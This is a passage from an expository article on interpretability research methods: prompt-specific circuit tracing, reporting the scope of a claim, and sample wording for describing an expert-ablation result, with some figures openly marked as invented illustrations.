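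The objection to averages applies well to prompts. If a model uses different experts for bare sums and word problems, a set chosen from the average of both may suit neither. But researchers have less excuse than neuropsychologists for stopping at one case, because they can mask S_A on another prompt in minutes, while no one can give a second patient the same injury. Researchers also cannot assume that prompts are alike, as Caramazza assumed minds are, because they are trying to find out whether that is true.

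### Tracing one circuit per prompt

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) study circuits one prompt at a time and then look for general patterns among prompts. They argue that prompts with the same meaning can produce different attention patterns, so averaging over them may blend several mechanisms into one account. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from a single run of the model and needs no corrupted version of the prompt.

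An attention head scores how strongly one token, the destination, should attend to another, the source. Leaving out scaling and some details of architecture, the score is

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the hidden states of the two tokens and $\Omega$ is a matrix of learned weights. The right-hand side splits the score into separate channels. The hidden state is a sum of what earlier components have written, so researchers can calculate what each component sends through each channel. Such a contribution is a signal. The tracing works backwards from the answer:

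1. Find the components that directly affect the score of the correct answer.
2. For each attention head among them, estimate how much every incoming signal contributes to its attention, taking into account that other tokens compete for the same attention.
3. Remove the largest signals one after another until the attention falls below a threshold. These signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the search for the attention heads that sent those signals, until none remain.

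Franco and colleagues applied this to identifying the indirect object. They used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

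To group the prompts, they represented each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their channels. The distance between two circuits is one minus their overlap. A clustering procedure then repeatedly merged the closest groups. The resulting families differed between models:

| Model | Effect of name order | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | two clearly separate families | no clear effect |
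| Pythia-160M | little effect | many small families |
| Gemma-2 2B | weak | weak |

In Gemma, circuits for prompts with the same wording were hardly more alike than circuits in general, which suggests that finer details of the prompt matter. Researchers can't infer from one model which prompt changes will matter in another, even when the models are as similar in size and architecture as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. A transfer test that varied only the wording in GPT-2 small would probably have made the model's circuit look more general than it is.

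Comparing only the components in each circuit produced weak groupings of prompts, and comparing the channels as well produced the sharpest ones. Prompts can therefore share components that carry different signals.

Franco and colleagues represented each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. Comparing the two representatives for GPT-2 small showed three kinds of relationship. Head 9 in layer 5 received almost the same signals in both circuits. In other cases, different heads received similar signals, as if one had replaced the other. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, appeared in both circuits but received very different signals. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responded to that mark. When the correct name came first, that mark was unavailable, and the copying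 head relied on more general signs of parallel structure.

Researchers can make a general claim of limited scope. For example, they can say how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object when the second name is the indirect object, without claiming that the model does the whole task this way. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that circuits would be a poor unit of study if every prompt had its own unrelated circuit, since no interpretation would then extend beyond its prompt.

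Language made less difference than sentence structure. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were also more alike. The correlation between circuit distance and syntactic distance was 0.83, but this comes from only six pairs of languages. So for addition, a translation of prompt A might be a less demanding test than an English sentence with a different structure.

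Neither shared experts nor membership of the same family guarantees transfer between prompts, and circuits from different groups of prompts can be very similar. Pythia's representative circuits for "working at" and "commuting to" belong to different wordings but contain almost the same attention heads. To support a claim about a family, researchers should ablate its representative circuit on other members and on new wordings that they assigned to the family in advance.

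Franco and colleagues note that the method has its own limits. They set the threshold by a rule of thumb, and a language model writes the descriptions of signals, so those descriptions are suggestive at best. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused the output of a feed-forward layer, and the experts of an MoE model are in those layers. The grouping procedure could still be useful for MoE models if researchers recorded the routing on many prompts, grouped the prompts by the experts they use, and tested one representative set per group by ablation.

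### Three proposals for reporting

Most single-prompt studies will not go that far, so their authors need a way of stating how far the result reaches. Joshi and colleagues want papers to specify the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. Let $P$ be the population of wordings that the claim covers and $D_w(S_A)$, as before, the accuracy lost in wording $w$. The two quantities at issue are

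$$\text{asked for: } \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\left[D_w(S_A)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{estimated: } D_A(S_A)$$

The term "addition experts" implies a claim about the quantity on the left, but the experiment on prompt A estimates the quantity on the right. Writing both down makes the difference obvious. Joshi and colleagues also provide a checklist for authors that covers which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

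A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers classified 53.5% as open to a stronger reading than the methods allowed. That figure is uncertain because language models classified the claims. When seven models repeated the classification under fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%.

The proposal requires extra work before the experiment and usually leads to a narrower claim. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic objection from Neel Nanda and others, who would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work there but fail elsewhere. They also cite evidence that edits to a model can stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. The pragmatic objection is reasonable when the prompt never changes, for instance in a product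 that puts every sum into the same sentence. Then $P$ contains only prompt A, and the two quantities are the same.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal conclusion. For S_A, these include that masking doesn't activate otherwise inactive experts and that accuracy on prompt A measures addition. The abstract should state whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section of the main text should list the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each. Authors should also test the core assumptions, show how sensitive the results are to them, or name a finding that would count against them. They should explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

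Lin and Liu found no such section in any of the ten papers they examined. Two coders then found none in 30 papers, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one. The coders also had low agreement on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Lin and Liu's disclosure rule would require an additional section and further experiments. They consider three objections: that interpretability is engineering, that formal disclosure is premature, and that the section would become boilerplate. They answer that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that it requires authors to state what their interventions already assume, without imposing a particular causal framework. They rely on reviewers to recognize boilerplate, which may not be enough because they also supply templates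 for authors to copy. None of the assumptions they list for activation patching concerns the choice of prompts, so a paper could disclose all of them and still generalize from prompt A to addition in general.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, deals with generalization from one model to another. He proposes naming the respects in which a mechanism should carry over:

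| Axis | What should match in another model |
|---|---|
| Functional | what the components do |
| Developmental | when they appear during training |
| Positional | where they are, in absolute or relative depth |
| Relational | how they interact with other components |
| Configurational | the region or structure they occupy among the model's weights or activations |

Trott tested two of these axes on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia model sizes. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all of them, but the layer varied. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4. A claim about timing would therefore have generalized better than a claim about layer. He identified the heads by their attention patterns and didn't test what they contribute to predictions.

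S_A's list of 48 expert numbers is of no use in another model, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers could still predict that a small set of experts selectively affects addition there too, perhaps at similar depths. Testing such predictions requires several comparable models, and testing predictions about timing requires saved copies from different stages of training, which Trott concedes few developers release. He thinks most of the field is looking for general mechanisms, though he agrees that generalization would not matter if interpretability aimed only to describe individual cases. He mentions prompts only as a possible further source of variation, so researchers would have to add axes such as prompt format and language themselves.

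For a single-prompt study, the estimand is the most useful of the three because stating it requires naming the population of prompts. One of the other two addresses whether the ablation supports a causal reading, and the other addresses whether the result should hold in other models.

### Wording the example

The verb matters as well as the scope. In Joshi and colleagues' coding scheme, a statement that ablating something lowers performance matches what an ablation shows. Saying that components "perform" a task, or calling them "the" circuit or necessary, is a stronger claim. A careful abstract should therefore avoid even "the model needs S_A", although it is a convenient shorthand.

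If the researchers ran no transfer test, they could write:

> We used the prompt "Answer with one number:" to choose 48 experts in model M, two in each of 24 layers, and masked their router scores. Accuracy on adding two numbers with this prompt fell from 90% to 40%, and accuracy on copying a number fell by 4 points. When we instead masked random sets with the same number of experts per layer, addition accuracy was 85%. We tested no other prompt, so the share of other wordings with a similar effect could be zero.

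If the set failed on prompt B, they would keep everything except the last sentence and continue:

> We also masked these experts on word problems with the same sums ("Mia has 47 apples and picks 25 more"), where the intact model scored 88%. This lowered accuracy by 3 points more than masking random sets did (95% interval −5 to 11). Masking 48 experts chosen on the word problems lowered it by 41 points more than random sets did. The original set's effect was below a quarter of that 41-point effect, the bound we had fixed in advance (one-sided test, 5% level). We therefore limit our claim to the original prompt.

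This version leaves open whether the model uses S_A in word problems and whether S_A is a set for bare sums in general.

Now suppose that they had instead tested ten paraphrases of prompt A, with the following invented results. The last sentence of the first version would become:

> We then masked the same experts on ten paraphrases, drawn at random from a list of 300 English instructions for adding two numbers, with 200 sums per condition. This lowered accuracy by 31 to 43 points more than masking random sets did. On every paraphrase, the effect was demonstrably more than half the effect of masking experts chosen for that paraphrase (ratios from 0.70 to 0.98). With 95% confidence, the set passes this test on at least 74% of the listed instructions. We did not test word problems, other languages or other models.

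The 74%, the lower bound for ten successes out of ten, applies only to the list of instructions, so readers need to know who wrote them and how much they vary. With that information, the paper could reasonably call S_A "a set of experts that affects bare sums in English", using "a" rather than "the" because another set might have the same effect. If space is short, the intervals and ratios can go in the main text, but the abstract still has to name the prompts, or readers will take the result to be about addition in general.
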